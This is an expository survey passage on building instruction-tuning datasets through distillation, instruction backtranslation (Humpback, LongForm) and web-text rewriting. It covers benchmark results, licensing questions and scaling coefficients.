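Some of Magpie's lead over the older datasets comes from its teachers, since OpenAI models from 2023 or earlier wrote most of the other answers. The Self-Instruct row is a fairer comparison because its answers came from the same teacher as the smaller Magpie set. Magpie did three times as well, so the prompts seem to matter a lot, though Magpie also had three times as many examples.

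The student of Llama 3 8B matched its teacher on AlpacaEval but was almost 20 points behind on maths (last column), and using the larger teacher didn't help. Few of Magpie's prompts involve reasoning, and over half ask for information. When the team added 150,000 examples of maths, code and reasoning to the larger teacher's set, the GSM8K score rose from 47.9% to 63.1%.

### Did the imitators learn anything but style?

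A year before Magpie, many people believed that training on ChatGPT's answers would let small open models catch up with it. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues tested this in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023) by training base models ranging from GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) to LLaMA (13 billion) to imitate ChatGPT, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens of data. Most of the data came from ShareGPT, and some came from a public comparison of human and ChatGPT answers and from Discord chatbots.

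About 70 paid raters compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts, without knowing which was which. They rated around 70% of the best imitation model's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better. But on tests of knowledge, programming and problem solving, the imitation models did no better than the base models, and sometimes worse. Using a larger base model helped, but adding more imitation data didn't.

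The imitators had learned to sound like ChatGPT. When ChatGPT answered with a list, plain LLaMA also used one 13% of the time, the imitator with the most training 81% of the time, and ChatGPT itself, answering a second time, 83% of the time. In one example, an imitator's explanation of a machine learning algorithm had a confident overview, a neat list of differences and a summary, but was completely wrong. Raters without expertise easily miss such errors, and GPT-4 as a judge showed the same pattern.

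Training on one narrow type of question worked much better than training on broad conversations. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write 6,000 short factual questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, a test built on Wikipedia. LLaMA 13B scored 20% on that test before fine-tuning, 15% after training on the broad conversations and 27% after training on the short factual questions. ChatGPT scored 31%.

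Answer format probably explains part of both changes. The test counts an answer only if it exactly matches the expected one, so a model trained on chatty conversations can lose marks for a correct answer, while one trained on terse answers has an advantage. The lack of progress on MMLU is better evidence against broad imitation, because format matters less on multiple-choice questions.

Gudibande and colleagues concluded that a model gets most of its ability from pre-training, which uses about a thousand times as much data as fine-tuning. Fine-tuning mostly makes that ability easier to use. It may even do harm, because a student model trained to state facts it never learned may start guessing. Despite the paper's title, the result is also encouraging for open projects. If a team already has a strong base model, a teacher's answers can replace expensive human examples of how an assistant should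 behave. The imitation models also became less toxic, because they copied ChatGPT's caution.

In June 2023, Microsoft's Orca gave reason to doubt the pessimistic conclusion. Microsoft asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 to explain their answers step by step, then trained a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about six million of these explanations. On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, Orca scored about 50%, roughly the same as ChatGPT and twice Vicuna's score. Orca was trained on far more data than the other 2023 imitation models, as well as on more detailed answers, so its results don't show how much the explanations alone contributed.

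The evidence grew much stronger once models began to write long reasoning traces, the working before a final answer. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1.2 million examples with traces from Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The fine-tuned model solved 53% of the problems in AIME 2025, a hard school maths competition, about 15 percentage points more than a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from its own reasoning model, R1. QwQ-32B was also a better teacher than R1, even though R1 scored higher on some of the tests.

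These results conflict less with the 2023 findings than they seem to. Gudibande and colleagues found that data concentrated on one kind of task works, and a million worked solutions in maths, science and code is a very large dataset of that kind. A trace also contains steps that a student model can reuse on new problems, whereas a fact about Tanzania helps only with questions about Tanzania. And the Qwen base models of 2025 had been trained on far more maths than LLaMA, so they had more existing ability for the traces to draw out. Distillation can transfer more than style, but general chat data is still a poor way to teach knowledge or maths.

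### The same questions with different teachers

Most comparisons between datasets change both the prompts and the teacher model. Ichinose, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding*, kept the prompts fixed. They had three teachers answer the same 250,333 English instructions from LMSYS-Chat-1M, then trained three base models on each set of answers. GPT-4o scored the trained models' answers on WildBench, which contains 1,024 requests from real users.

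| Student | Qwen3 8B as teacher | Qwen3 30B as teacher | Gemma 3 27B as teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 30.4 | 30.7 | 34.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.0 | 42.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 60.2 | 57.3 | 60.5 |

The base model mattered more than the teacher, even on a chat test where style counts for a lot. Changing the teacher shifted a student's score by at most six points, whereas Qwen3 8B beat Llama 3.1 8B by 12 to 16 points when both had the same teacher.

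However, the teacher's own training made a big difference. The Allen Institute for AI publishes its Olmo 3 model at several stages of training, so Ichinose and colleagues could have the 7-billion-parameter version answer the same instructions after SFT only and again after further training with DPO and reinforcement learning. Using answers from the later stage instead of the earlier one raised the Llama student's WildBench score from 32.6 to 48.0 and the Qwen student's from 39.8 to 55.2. Their length-corrected AlpacaEval scores rose by 11 to 13 points.

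Neither student trained on preference pairs, but both got much of the benefit of preference training by copying answers from a model that had been through it. This makes SFT data from a well-trained teacher more valuable to teams that can't afford preference data. However, the experiment doesn't separate the effects of DPO from those of reinforcement learning, and the tests measure how highly a judge rates an answer, not whether the students also became more accurate.

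The main purpose of the study was to test a new way to write answers. If a student can't absorb its teacher's knowledge through SFT, as the 2023 critique suggested, then the answers might work better with less of that knowledge and more of the behaviour that post-training added. Contrastive decoding tries to do this by comparing the teacher with its own base model. For each possible next token $v$, the score is

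$$s(v) = \log P_{\text{post}}(v) - \log P_{\text{pre}}(v)$$

where $P_{\text{post}}$ is the probability from the post-trained model and $P_{\text{pre}}$ is the one from the base model. The token with the highest score wins, provided that $P_{\text{post}}$ is at least a set fraction of the probability of the post-trained model's favourite token. For one teacher that fraction was 0.06. Suppose an answer to the bread question could begin in three ways:

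| First word | $P_{\text{post}}$ | $P_{\text{pre}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.41 |
| Sure | 0.30 | 0.02 | 2.71 |
| Zebra | 0.0001 | 0.0000001 | 6.91, but excluded |

"Sure" is chosen because post-training made it fifteen times as likely. "Bread" is the most likely word, but the base model would often write it too. "Zebra" would be chosen over both without the minimum, which is 0.06 × 0.45 = 0.027 here.

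With GPT-4o as the judge, student models trained on the contrastive answers beat those trained on ordinary answers in all nine pairings of teacher and student, by 1.4 to 6.0 points, even though a separate judge had rated the two sets of training answers about equally good. When the newer GPT-5.5 judged a 300-question subset for seven of the pairings, the gains shrank to between zero and 2.1 points, which is within the likely margin of error. The method favours words typical of an assistant, and GPT-4o's scores may simply reflect a bias towards that style. The Olmo result deserves more confidence than the new method because the difference was far larger, but nobody has reported that result with the newer judge.

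### Who may use the answers?

Taori and colleagues banned commercial use of Alpaca partly because it inherited LLaMA's non-commercial licence and partly because its training data included output from an OpenAI model, which OpenAI's terms forbade using to develop competing models. Permissively licensed base models soon solved the first problem, but changing the base model doesn't remove restrictions on the training data.

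Terms of use are a contract between a provider and its customer, whereas a dataset's licence is a permission from whoever published it. UltraChat carries the permissive MIT licence, although ChatGPT wrote both sides of its dialogues. That licence can't cancel OpenAI's terms, but it's unclear whether those terms bind someone who downloads the file and never agreed to them. Copyright may not help the provider much either, since US law requires a human author. OpenAssistant and Databricks largely avoided these questions by telling their contributors not to use ChatGPT's text.

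Open-weight teachers can also come with conditions. Llama 3's licence prohibited using its output to improve other language models. Meta dropped that rule with Llama 3.1 but required developers who trained a model on the output and distributed it to put "Llama" in its name. Qwen3 and Olmo 3 use the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no such conditions, so a developer in 2026 can find capable teachers without accepting a ban on competition.

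Which conditions apply can be hard to find out, because datasets often borrow from one another. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (2023) traced the origins and licences of 1,858 datasets in 44 popular fine-tuning collections. It found that hosting sites left out the licence for more than 70% of datasets and that the error rate in licensing information was above 50%. Someone who relies on the label on a download page may therefore break a non-commercial licence without knowing it.

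In September 2026, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026), accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI in a joint advisory of extracting billions of tokens from American models. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate research technique. They object that the companies broke the providers' terms, used intermediaries to get around regional bans, and made distillation the core of their development instead of a supplement to it.

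China's commerce ministry rejected the accusations the same month. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, the ministry called them groundless and accused Washington of a double standard, saying that distillation is a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones. The ministry is right that the technique is standard, but the agencies had already conceded that, and the reported reply doesn't address the alleged use of intermediaries.

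Some details in the advisory are doubtful. It lists models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after the original R1. DeepSeek could have used them for later updates, but not in the period given. Moonshot's list includes gpt-oss-20b, which OpenAI had released under Apache 2.0. These errors are a reason not to rely on the lists for which model was trained on which, though they don't clear the companies.

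The advisory also recommends that providers subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. A researcher who collects many answers for an honest study could look like a distiller to an automated detector and unknowingly end up with a damaged dataset.

DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence and explicitly allowed others to distil it, and many open reasoning datasets contain its traces. If R1 did learn from American models in breach of their terms, those datasets contain some of what it learned, under a licence that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic agreed to.

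## How does instruction backtranslation turn web pages into training examples?

Instruction backtranslation takes answers that people have already written on ordinary web pages and has a model write only the questions. Li and colleagues at Meta introduced the method in 2023 and named the resulting models Humpback. Distillation, by contrast, ties an open project to a stronger model and its terms of use.

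### Backtranslation in machine translation

A translation system learns from pairs of sentences that mean the same thing in two languages. Such pairs are scarce, while text in a single language is plentiful. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, had 4.2 million English–German pairs and 160 million German sentences with no English counterpart. They trained a German-to-English system, used it to translate 3.6 million of the German sentences, and added the new pairs to the training data for their English-to-German system. On a 2015 news test, that system's score rose from 22.8 to 25.7 BLEU, a measure of overlap with a human translation.

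The machine-made English contained mistakes, but the system was learning to write German, and people had written all the German. Mistakes in the English had little effect. Sennrich and colleagues' system scored 23.6 BLEU on German without any backtranslated text, and 26.0 with English from their weakest backward system. Better backward systems raised the quality of the English from 22.3 to 28.3 BLEU, but the German score rose only to 26.6.

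In instruction backtranslation, a passage from a web page replaces the German sentence, and the instruction replaces the English one. Li and colleagues assume that some web text would already be a good answer to some request, and that a model can work out what that request would be. The first assumption is much less reliable than its equivalent in translation. A translator might need to write almost any German sentence, but a lot of web text is advertising, navigation menus or chatter, which doesn't answer anything a person would ask an assistant. The method therefore needs a selection step that the original backtranslation didn't have.

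### One passage, step by step

Suppose a bakery's website has a section called "Storing your loaf":

Sourdough stays fresh for three or four days in a paper bag or a bread bin. The fridge is a bad place for it, because starch recrystallises fastest just above freezing and the crumb turns hard. If you won't finish the loaf in time, you can freeze it in slices and toast them straight from the freezer.

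Li and colleagues collected 502,133 passages from the English part of ClueWeb, a research collection of popular web pages. They extracted the text under each heading and kept passages of 600 to 3,000 characters. They dropped repetitive passages and those under headings such as "advertisement" or "free newsletter".

The seed data was 3,200 pairs from OpenAssistant, each made up of an opening prompt in English and the reply that volunteers ranked first. Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA on these pairs once in each direction. The backward model learned to produce the instruction $x$ from the answer $y$, so its loss is the SFT loss with $x$ and $y$ swapped.

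Given the bakery's passage, the backward model might write "How should I store sourdough so that it stays fresh?" Li and colleagues call this step self-augmentation. It can turn some unpromising text into usable examples. One passage in their data was a promotional page for a sports coaching business. The backward model wrote a request from the owner asking what material to give parents who enquire, and the page is a reasonable answer.

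The forward model, $M_0$, learned from the same 3,200 pairs in the usual direction. In the next step, self-curation, it rated every instruction and passage together on a five-point scale:

| Score | Description in the rating prompt, shortened |
|---|---|
| 1 | Incomplete, vague, off-topic or promotional, or someone's personal experience from a blog |
| 2 | Covers most of the request without answering it directly |
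| 3 | Helpful and complete, but reads like an excerpt from a blog or web page |
| 4 | Complete and clear, written from an AI assistant's perspective, with minor room for improvement |
| 5 | A perfect assistant's answer, expert and engaging, with nothing irrelevant |

Much of the rating scale is about style. The main difference between a 3 and a 4 is whether the text sounds like an assistant wrote it, and no level explicitly requires the text to be true. The levels also overlap, because a useful blog post about someone's own experience fits both 1 and 3.

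Suppose $M_0$ gives the bakery pair a 4. The strictest set takes only scores of at least 4.5, so the pair is left out of the first selection. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaMA again, on the seed data plus the selected pairs, to get a better model called $M_1$, which rated all the pairs again. If $M_1$ gives the bakery pair a 5, the pair joins the second selection. The team combined this selection with the seed data to train $M_2$, the final Humpback model.

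Each training example also carries a tag that shows where it came from. For seed examples the tag is "Answer in the style of an AI Assistant." For web examples it is "Answer with knowledge from web search." The bakery's finished example therefore has three parts:

| Part | Text |
|---|---|
| Tag | Answer with knowledge from web search. |
| Instruction | How should I store sourdough so that it stays fresh? |
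| Answer to reproduce | The bakery's passage, word for word |

### How much did selection and tagging help?

The second round left 41,821 pairs in the strictest set, about 8% of the total. A looser set, of pairs scoring at least 4, had 195,043. To test whether the selection mattered, Li and colleagues fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter LLaMA models on different amounts of selected and unselected data. Adding unselected pairs brought no improvement, but the models kept improving with more selected pairs, and the strictest set worked best.

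The web pairs couldn't replace the seed examples from OpenAssistant. Even a model trained only on the most strictly filtered web pairs did no better than one trained only on the seed examples, while a model trained on both did much better than either. Li and colleagues think the model learns how an assistant answers from the seed examples, and the web pairs widen the range of subjects.

$M_0$ and $M_1$ were rather poor at selecting high-quality pairs. One of the researchers labelled 250 pairs by hand and found that about 20% were high quality. The table shows each selector's precision (the share of its chosen pairs that were high quality) and recall (the share of the high-quality pairs that it chose). The last column is the win rate of a 7B model trained on 100 of the chosen pairs.

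| Selector | Precision | Recall | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| $M_0$ | 0.44 | 0.09 | 35.7% |
| $M_1$ | 0.52 | 0.44 | 37.7% |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 41.0% |

If exactly 50 of the 250 pairs were good, $M_1$ accepted about 22 of them and about 20 bad ones. This is far better than random selection, which would give a precision of 0.20, and the second round found many more good pairs than the first. But it suggests that nearly half of the strictest set would fail a careful human check. The share that would fail could be even higher, because $M_1$'s precision and recall imply that it accepted about 17% of the labelled pairs, twice the rate for the full collection.

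Li and colleagues take the rising win rates as evidence that better selection makes better models. That is plausible, but each win rate has a standard error of about three points, so the two-point gain from $M_0$ to $M_1$ could easily be chance. GPT-4 was clearly the best selector, but using it for the actual selection would have made Humpback partly a product of distillation, which the project was meant to avoid.

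The tags also come from machine translation. According to *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a report on Meta's many-language translation system, marking backtranslated examples helps a model tell noisy data from clean data and avoid overfitting to the noise. Li and colleagues tested the tags both in training and in the prompt at test time:

| Tags in training | Tags in the prompt at test time | Win rate |
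|---|---|---|
| No | None | 59.96% |
| Yes | None | 62.70% |
| Yes | Seed tag | 62.69% |
| Yes | Both tags | 66.47% |

The best result came from using both tags, which never appeared together in training. By contrast, *Translationese as a Language in "Multilingual" NMT* (2019) recounts that Caswell and colleagues, who introduced tagging, got worse translations when they also tagged the text to be translated. Perhaps the results differ because Humpback's web tag marks text with more information, while the translation tag marks inputs with more mistakes. These win rates have standard errors of about three points, so the benefit of tagging is likely but not certain.

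### How good were the Humpback models?

Li and colleagues tested the larger models on the same early version of AlpacaEval used to rank the OpenAssistant models. They mainly compared them with other LLaMA models not trained on a stronger model's output, including LIMA, which was trained on 1,000 carefully chosen examples.

| Model | Training data | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback 65B | 3,200 seed examples plus selected web pairs | 83.7% |
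| Humpback 33B | The same | 79.8% |
| Guanaco 65B | About 9,000 OpenAssistant examples | 71.8% |
| LIMA 65B | 1,000 hand-picked examples | 62.7% |
| Vicuna 33B | About 140,000 distilled examples | 89.0% |
| WizardLM 13B | About 190,000 distilled examples | 86.3% |

Humpback easily outperformed the other models trained without distillation, but it scored below the best distilled models. Vicuna 33B, from LMSYS, scored nine points higher than the Humpback model of the same size, and WizardLM beat the largest Humpback model despite having a fifth as many parameters.

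The GPT-4 judge's biases probably distorted both gaps. Its bias toward long answers would help Humpback against Guanaco, because the selected web passages averaged 1,663 characters, while the seed answers, which come from the same source as Guanaco's training data, averaged 1,072. The AlpacaEval leaderboard also carried a warning that the judge may favour models fine-tuned on GPT-4's output, which would help some of the distilled models against Humpback.

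Human raters also preferred Humpback to LIMA, Guanaco, text-davinci-003 and Anthropic's Claude. Li and colleagues chose 29 raters from 1,000 applicants, using a screening test of ten difficult comparisons, and showed them pairs of answers in random order. The result makes it unlikely that GPT-4's quirks alone produced Humpback's lead over LIMA and Guanaco. Answer length could still have affected the result. Dubois and colleagues explain that AlpacaEval's designers originally didn't correct for length because human raters showed a similar bias.

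Li and colleagues describe the human results as consistent with GPT-4's judgments, but the results for Claude don't seem to be. Claude scored 88.4% on AlpacaEval, almost five points above the best Humpback model, yet the human raters preferred Humpback. Both results could be right, because the two tests used different questions and AlpacaEval compared each model with text-davinci-003 rather than with each other. But the human comparison is weak evidence that Humpback had caught up with a leading commercial model.

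Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2024) later compared the datasets more fairly in *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*, training Llama 2 7B on 12,800 examples from each of several sources. The win rate was 70.8% with the original web pairs, 72.7% with ShareGPT conversations and 72.3% with Evol-Instruct. A large part of Vicuna's nine-point lead therefore probably came from factors other than data quality, such as the amount of data.

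The project's title calls the method "self-alignment", which is fair in that no stronger model wrote or judged the training data. But the model depended on people at every stage. Volunteers wrote and ranked the seed examples, web authors wrote the rest of the answers, and researchers wrote the rating scale. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* (2025) criticises backtranslation methods for depending on seed data or a teacher, wasting many of the pairs they generate, and inheriting the biases of a small seed set. They do waste pairs, but generating an instruction takes little compute. For an open project, access to the text may be a bigger obstacle, because ClueWeb is not free.

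### The scaling coefficients

Li and colleagues also measured how quickly models improve as a dataset grows. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on between 100 and 51,200 examples from each source, as far as the source allowed, and fitted a line to the results:

$$w = \alpha \log N + C$$

Here $w$ is the win rate, $N$ is the number of examples, $\alpha$ is the slope, and $C$ is a constant for each dataset. A logarithm grows by the same amount every time $N$ doubles, so the formula implies that going from 100 to 200 examples raises the win rate as much as going from 20,000 to 40,000.

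| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | $\alpha$ |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | Web authors and OpenAssistant volunteers | 6.95 |
| WizardLM | OpenAI chat models | 5.69 |
| Alpaca-GPT4 | GPT-4 | 5.40 |
| Vicuna | OpenAI chat models | 4.53 |
| OpenAssistant | Volunteers | 4.43 |
| LIMA | Mostly users of question-and-answer sites | 2.86 |
| Alpaca | text-davinci-003 | 1.99 |
| FLAN v2 | Academic datasets | 0.22 |

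Li and colleagues don't give the base of the logarithm. With $\alpha = 6.95$, doubling the data adds 2.1 points to the win rate in base 10, 4.8 with natural logarithms and 6.95 in base 2. A 7B model trained on 100 selected pairs had a win rate of about 38%. Going from 100 examples to 51,200 takes nine doublings, which would raise that rate to about 56% in base 10, about 81% with natural logarithms (slightly above the 33B model) and over 100% in base 2. Base 10 therefore looks most likely, but this is a rough check because the starting figure comes from a separate experiment.

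Ratios between coefficients don't depend on the base. Doubling the Humpback data adds 6.95 / 4.43 = 1.57 times as much as doubling the OpenAssistant data, and about 3.5 times as much as doubling the Alpaca data. The two Alpaca datasets are especially useful to compare because they share their instructions. Replacing text-davinci-003's answers with GPT-4's raised the coefficient from 1.99 to 5.40, although a bias of the GPT-4 judge towards its own style may account for some of the increase.

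A dataset with a steeper slope can still be worse at some sizes, since $C$ can differ as well. LIMA's slope is less reliable than most, because the dataset has only about 1,000 examples and covers just the bottom of the range. Nguyen and colleagues found that, with 12,800 examples on Llama 2, the web pairs did no better than Evol-Instruct or ShareGPT, which have lower slopes in the table. One set of runs with one base model is therefore not enough to show that Humpback's data scales best. There is stronger evidence that thousands of extra good examples keep helping, which counts against LIMA's argument that about a thousand are enough.

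### What the training didn't fix

On 41 of 251 test prompts, Humpback beat the reference answer and a model trained on the seed data alone did not. Thirty of these prompts asked for information or advice, and only three involved reasoning. A win does not mean the answer was correct. Li and colleagues list one of the three as an improvement in mathematical reasoning, although Humpback got it wrong. The question asks for Jeff's average speed when he jogs round a 3-mile course twice, in 20 minutes and then 25. He covers 6 miles in 45 minutes, so the answer is 8 miles per hour. The seed model used the distance of only one lap and answered 4. Humpback included both laps, but divided 6 miles by 45 minutes and answered 13.33.

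Results on knowledge tests were mixed. With no worked examples in the prompt, fine-tuning raised the 65B model's MMLU score from 54.8% to 59.0%. But plain LLaMA reached 63.4% with five worked examples, so fine-tuning probably made existing knowledge easier to use without adding much. Fine-tuning also raised accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, from 56.0% to 73.0%, but lowered it on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, from 82.8% to 78.9%.

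Humpback also struggled with unusual formats and very precise instructions. It failed when users asked for a picture of a cat made of text characters, a film scene in Old English, or a sentence of praise with every word starting with Y. Passages like the bakery's contain almost nothing like this, and the rating scale favours ordinary assistant prose, so more web pairs of the same kind probably wouldn't help.

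Training on web text could also have made the model more biased. Li and colleagues checked this with CrowS-Pairs, which measures whether a model can recognise biased statements about nine kinds of group. Average accuracy rose from 50% for LLaMA to 60% for Humpback, but accuracy on gender fell from 50% to 45%. They rightly warn that a model that recognises biased statements may still produce them.

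Neither the seed data nor the web data included examples written to teach safe behaviour. Humpback still mostly gave cautious answers or refused when tested on 30 sensitive prompts. For example, when asked how to drug a neighbour's barking dog, it declined and suggested earplugs. Its answers tended to be safer with only the seed tag in the prompt, perhaps because that tag steers the model towards the volunteers' writing and away from the open web. The two-tag prompt, which gave the best win rate, may therefore be less safe. Thirty prompts are too few to show how the model would respond to deliberate misuse.

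### LongForm

*LongForm* (Köksal, Schick and colleagues, 2023) used the same basic idea a few months before Humpback, under the name "reverse instructions". Li and colleagues treat it as concurrent work, and Timo Schick is an author of both papers. The two methods differ mainly in which model generated the instructions and when the filtering took place.

LongForm used text-davinci-003, Alpaca's teacher model, to write instructions, so it needed no seed data or backward model. Given a passage, the model wrote an instruction that the passage could answer. The prompt used a formal style for half of the passages and imitated a chatbot user or a search engine query for the others. LongForm also added length requirements, such as "Respond in 5 sentences", to some instructions. This is partial distillation, since the stronger model supplies only the instructions.

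Köksal and colleagues filtered their text before writing any instructions and did not score the finished pairs. They took 10,000 passages from C4, a large collection of web text, and 5,000 from Wikipedia. For C4, they considered only pages whose links had at least three upvotes on Reddit, grouped them by content, and took one page from each group so that no subject would dominate. They also added 12,739 examples from sources such as Stack Exchange, WikiHow and academic datasets.

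Raters found 97 of 100 LongForm instructions relevant to their passages, while Li and colleagues considered only 20% of their pairs high quality. Part of the difference may come from LongForm's better choice of passages and stronger model, but relevance is also an easier standard to meet than quality. "Describe your favourite snack food" is a relevant instruction for a blog post about pizza rolls, but the post would still be a strange answer from an AI assistant.

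The two teams also measured success differently. Köksal and colleagues mainly used METEOR, which compares a model's text with a human-written reference. On recipes, long answers and short stories, their 7B LLaMA model scored 19.7, compared with 14.6 for a model trained on Alpaca's data. Adding the web and Wikipedia passages to the academic tasks raised the score from 13.6 to 19.9, so unscored pairs clearly helped on this measure. But METEOR gives higher scores to text that resembles human writing, while a GPT-4 judge scores how good an assistant's answer is, so unselected web text can raise METEOR scores without improving the judge's ratings.

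Köksal and colleagues noticed a drawback of using passages exactly as people wrote them. A news article often contains far more than its instruction asks for, and a model trained on such pairs sometimes gives long answers to simple questions.

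## Should the web text be kept, rewritten or scaled up?

Humpback's training data kept each web passage word for word. The bakery's section on storing a loaf happens to read like an answer, but other passages stray from the guessed instruction or start in the middle of a thought. Strict selection removes the worst passages, but also loses any knowledge they contained. Later projects tried to preserve that knowledge by rewriting the passages.

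### Rewriting the passage

Nguyen and colleagues replaced ClueWeb with Dolma, an open collection of web text, which solved the access problem. Their method, back-and-forth translation, starts with Humpback's guessing and scoring steps. About 14% of pairs got the top score of 5, and Llama 2 70B Chat rewrote the passages in those pairs as better answers. The researchers prompted it to copy text where possible and to try not to add new facts.

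They fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on several versions of the data and measured win rates against text-davinci-003:

| Training answers | Examples | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dolma passages, filtered | 51,200 | 87.4% |
| Dolma passages, rewritten without filtering | 51,200 | 90.5% |
| Dolma passages, filtered and rewritten | 51,200 | 91.7% |
| Humpback's ClueWeb passages | 41,800 | 88.2% |
| Dolma passages, filtered and rewritten | 25,600 | 90.2% |
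| Llama 2 70B Chat's own answers to the same instructions | 25,600 | 87.6% |

Rewriting helped more than filtering, but it also brought in a strong chat model, so the first four rows can't separate the value of the web page from the value of distillation. The last two rows isolate the page's effect because the same model wrote both sets of answers, once with the page in view and once without. Having the page raised the score by 2.6 points, but with AlpacaEval's length correction and GPT-4 Turbo as the reference model, the scores were almost the same (17.9% against 17.8%).

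A win rate is a poor measure of factual accuracy, though, and the page may matter more for accuracy. One instruction asked when the Chicago Symphony Orchestra first toured Russia and Eastern Europe. Without the page, Llama 2 made up a 1971 tour and a Grammy-winning recording. With it, the model gave the page's date of November 1990 and the two recordings from that tour, but also added a paragraph congratulating a conductor, because the page had such a paragraph. The scoring model had given this pair a 1, so the normal procedure would have discarded it.

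The rewriter could also make up details even when it had the source text. One top-scoring pair matched a request for a press release with a single sentence about Apple buying the music app Shazam. Llama 2 turned the sentence into a long press release with quotes from both chief executives that were not in the passage. Made-up details do less harm in a press release than in a factual answer, but Nguyen and colleagues reused Humpback's tags, so this example would have carried the tag "Answer with knowledge from web search."

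They also measured how far the rewriting moved the text from human writing, using MAUVE, which scores the similarity of two collections of text from 0 to 1. Two samples of Llama 2's own answers scored 0.96 against each other. The original passages scored 0.03 against Llama 2's answers, and the rewritten ones scored 0.34. The rewritten answers still had more varied phrasing than Llama 2's own answers, though slightly less than the web text.

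### Answering first and checking the page afterwards

For a third of their examples in *Instruction-Tuning Data Synthesis from Scratch via Web Reconstruction*, Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025) start from a model's answer instead of the web page's text. The model guesses an instruction from the page, answers it without looking at the page, and then corrects its answer against the page. For example, if the model's first answer recommended keeping sourdough in the fridge, it could use a bakery's page to correct that advice.

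In the other two thirds, the page becomes part of the user's message. The model writes a request such as "Turn this page into a checklist for customers", attaches the page and carries out the request. Messy pages that would make poor answers can still be used this way. Making 100,000 examples with GPT-4o mini cost $38.57.

Jiang and colleagues also made sets of 100,000 examples with Llama 3 70B and trained Llama 3 8B on each. The model trained on Web Reconstruction data averaged 28.2 on tests of instruction following, while the one trained on plain backtranslation data averaged 13.7. Both methods used the same pages and the same model, but Llama 3 70B wrote only the instructions in backtranslation and wrote the answers too in Web Reconstruction, so the comparison is less controlled than it looks.

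Magpie is a better control for the strength of the answering model, because Llama 3 70B wrote its answers without any web page. Magpie scored 24.2 in that setup. When GPT-4o mini wrote the answers for both methods, Web Reconstruction scored 33.7 and Magpie scored 30.0. The two methods still use different prompts, so these gaps of about four points aren't purely the effect of the web pages. Most of the 14.5-point lead over backtranslation probably comes from letting a strong model write the answers.

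Removing the correction step gives a more direct test of the page's value. The average over three instruction-following tests fell from 28.4 to 27.9, and the average over four tests of knowledge, science, maths and code fell from 52.4 to 51.9. Jiang and colleagues call the first drop substantial, which seems too strong a word for half a point. On AlpacaEval alone the score fell by 2.6 points, while on IFEval, which checks whether a model obeys explicit constraints, it rose. However, only a third of the examples go through the correction step, which limits how much it could help.

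Peng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HSS-Synth*, use a fresh answer to test whether the guessed instruction fits the page. Their data covers 14 fields in the humanities and social sciences, broadly defined, and Qwen3-30B-A3B does all the writing and checking:

1. Select good documents from a web collection and clean up their text.
2. Write an instruction for each document, with detailed requirements and a persona for the person asking.
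3. Answer the instruction without the document.
4. Keep the pair only if the fresh answer matches the document's main content and the instruction makes sense without it.
5. Answer the instruction again with the document in view, and keep this answer for training.

Qwen3 8B averaged 51.3 across eight groups of tests when trained on the fresh answers without the check. Adding the check raised the average to 55.2, and using the final answers raised it to 57.8. About 60% of the gain from the check came from one group, the tests on long texts, where the score rose from 28.4 to 47.2. Using the documents themselves as answers, as LongForm does, gave an average of only 37.6 with the same documents and writing model, well below the base model's 50.7 before this training.

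A pair can pass the check only if the model can produce the document's main content without seeing the document, so the instruction must spell that content out or the model must have learned it already. Peng and colleagues ask for instructions that summarise the key points, and their inputs average 253 tokens. A short question such as "How should I store sourdough?" contains none of the document's advice. If the model's own answer recommended the fridge, the check would reject the pair even though the bakery was right and the model was wrong.

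Little of the human wording survives. When the model could see the document, the longest run of text its output shared with the document roughly doubled, but the overlap of four-token sequences rose only from 25 to 27. Qwen had also already cleaned up the document used in this comparison.

### Doing without seed examples or a stronger model

Rewriting makes an open project depend on a chat model again, which Humpback had mostly avoided. *CYCLE-INSTRUCT* goes the other way and removes even the seed examples. It splits text into paragraphs and treats any paragraph with a question mark as a question and everything else as an answer. After a model has tidied both kinds, two copies of the same base model teach each other:

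1. The answering model writes an answer $\hat{a}$ to each real question $q$.
2. The questioning model learns to recover $q$ from $\hat{a}$.
3. The questioning model writes a question $\hat{q}$ for each real answer $a$.
4. The answering model learns to recover $a$ from $\hat{q}$.

The two training losses are

$$\mathcal{L}_{A \to Q} = -\log P(q \mid \hat{a}), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{Q \to A} = -\log P(a \mid \hat{q})$$

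In both, as in machine translation, the invented text is the input and the text from the collection is the target. An optional last step drops the 5% of pairs that the models reconstruct worst.

The experiments used Llama 3.1 8B, and each score is the average across four tests of knowledge and reasoning. "Seed-based" is the best result from backtranslation with 5% to 20% of the true pairs as seed data.

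| Text | Base model | Seed-based | Cycle-Instruct, filtered | Trained on complete pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions with GPT-4 answers | 47.1 | 50.8 | 54.2 | 55.0 |
| Dolly | 47.1 | 48.0 | 51.0 | 53.5 |
| OpenAssistant messages | 47.1 | 50.8 | 52.0 | 51.7 |
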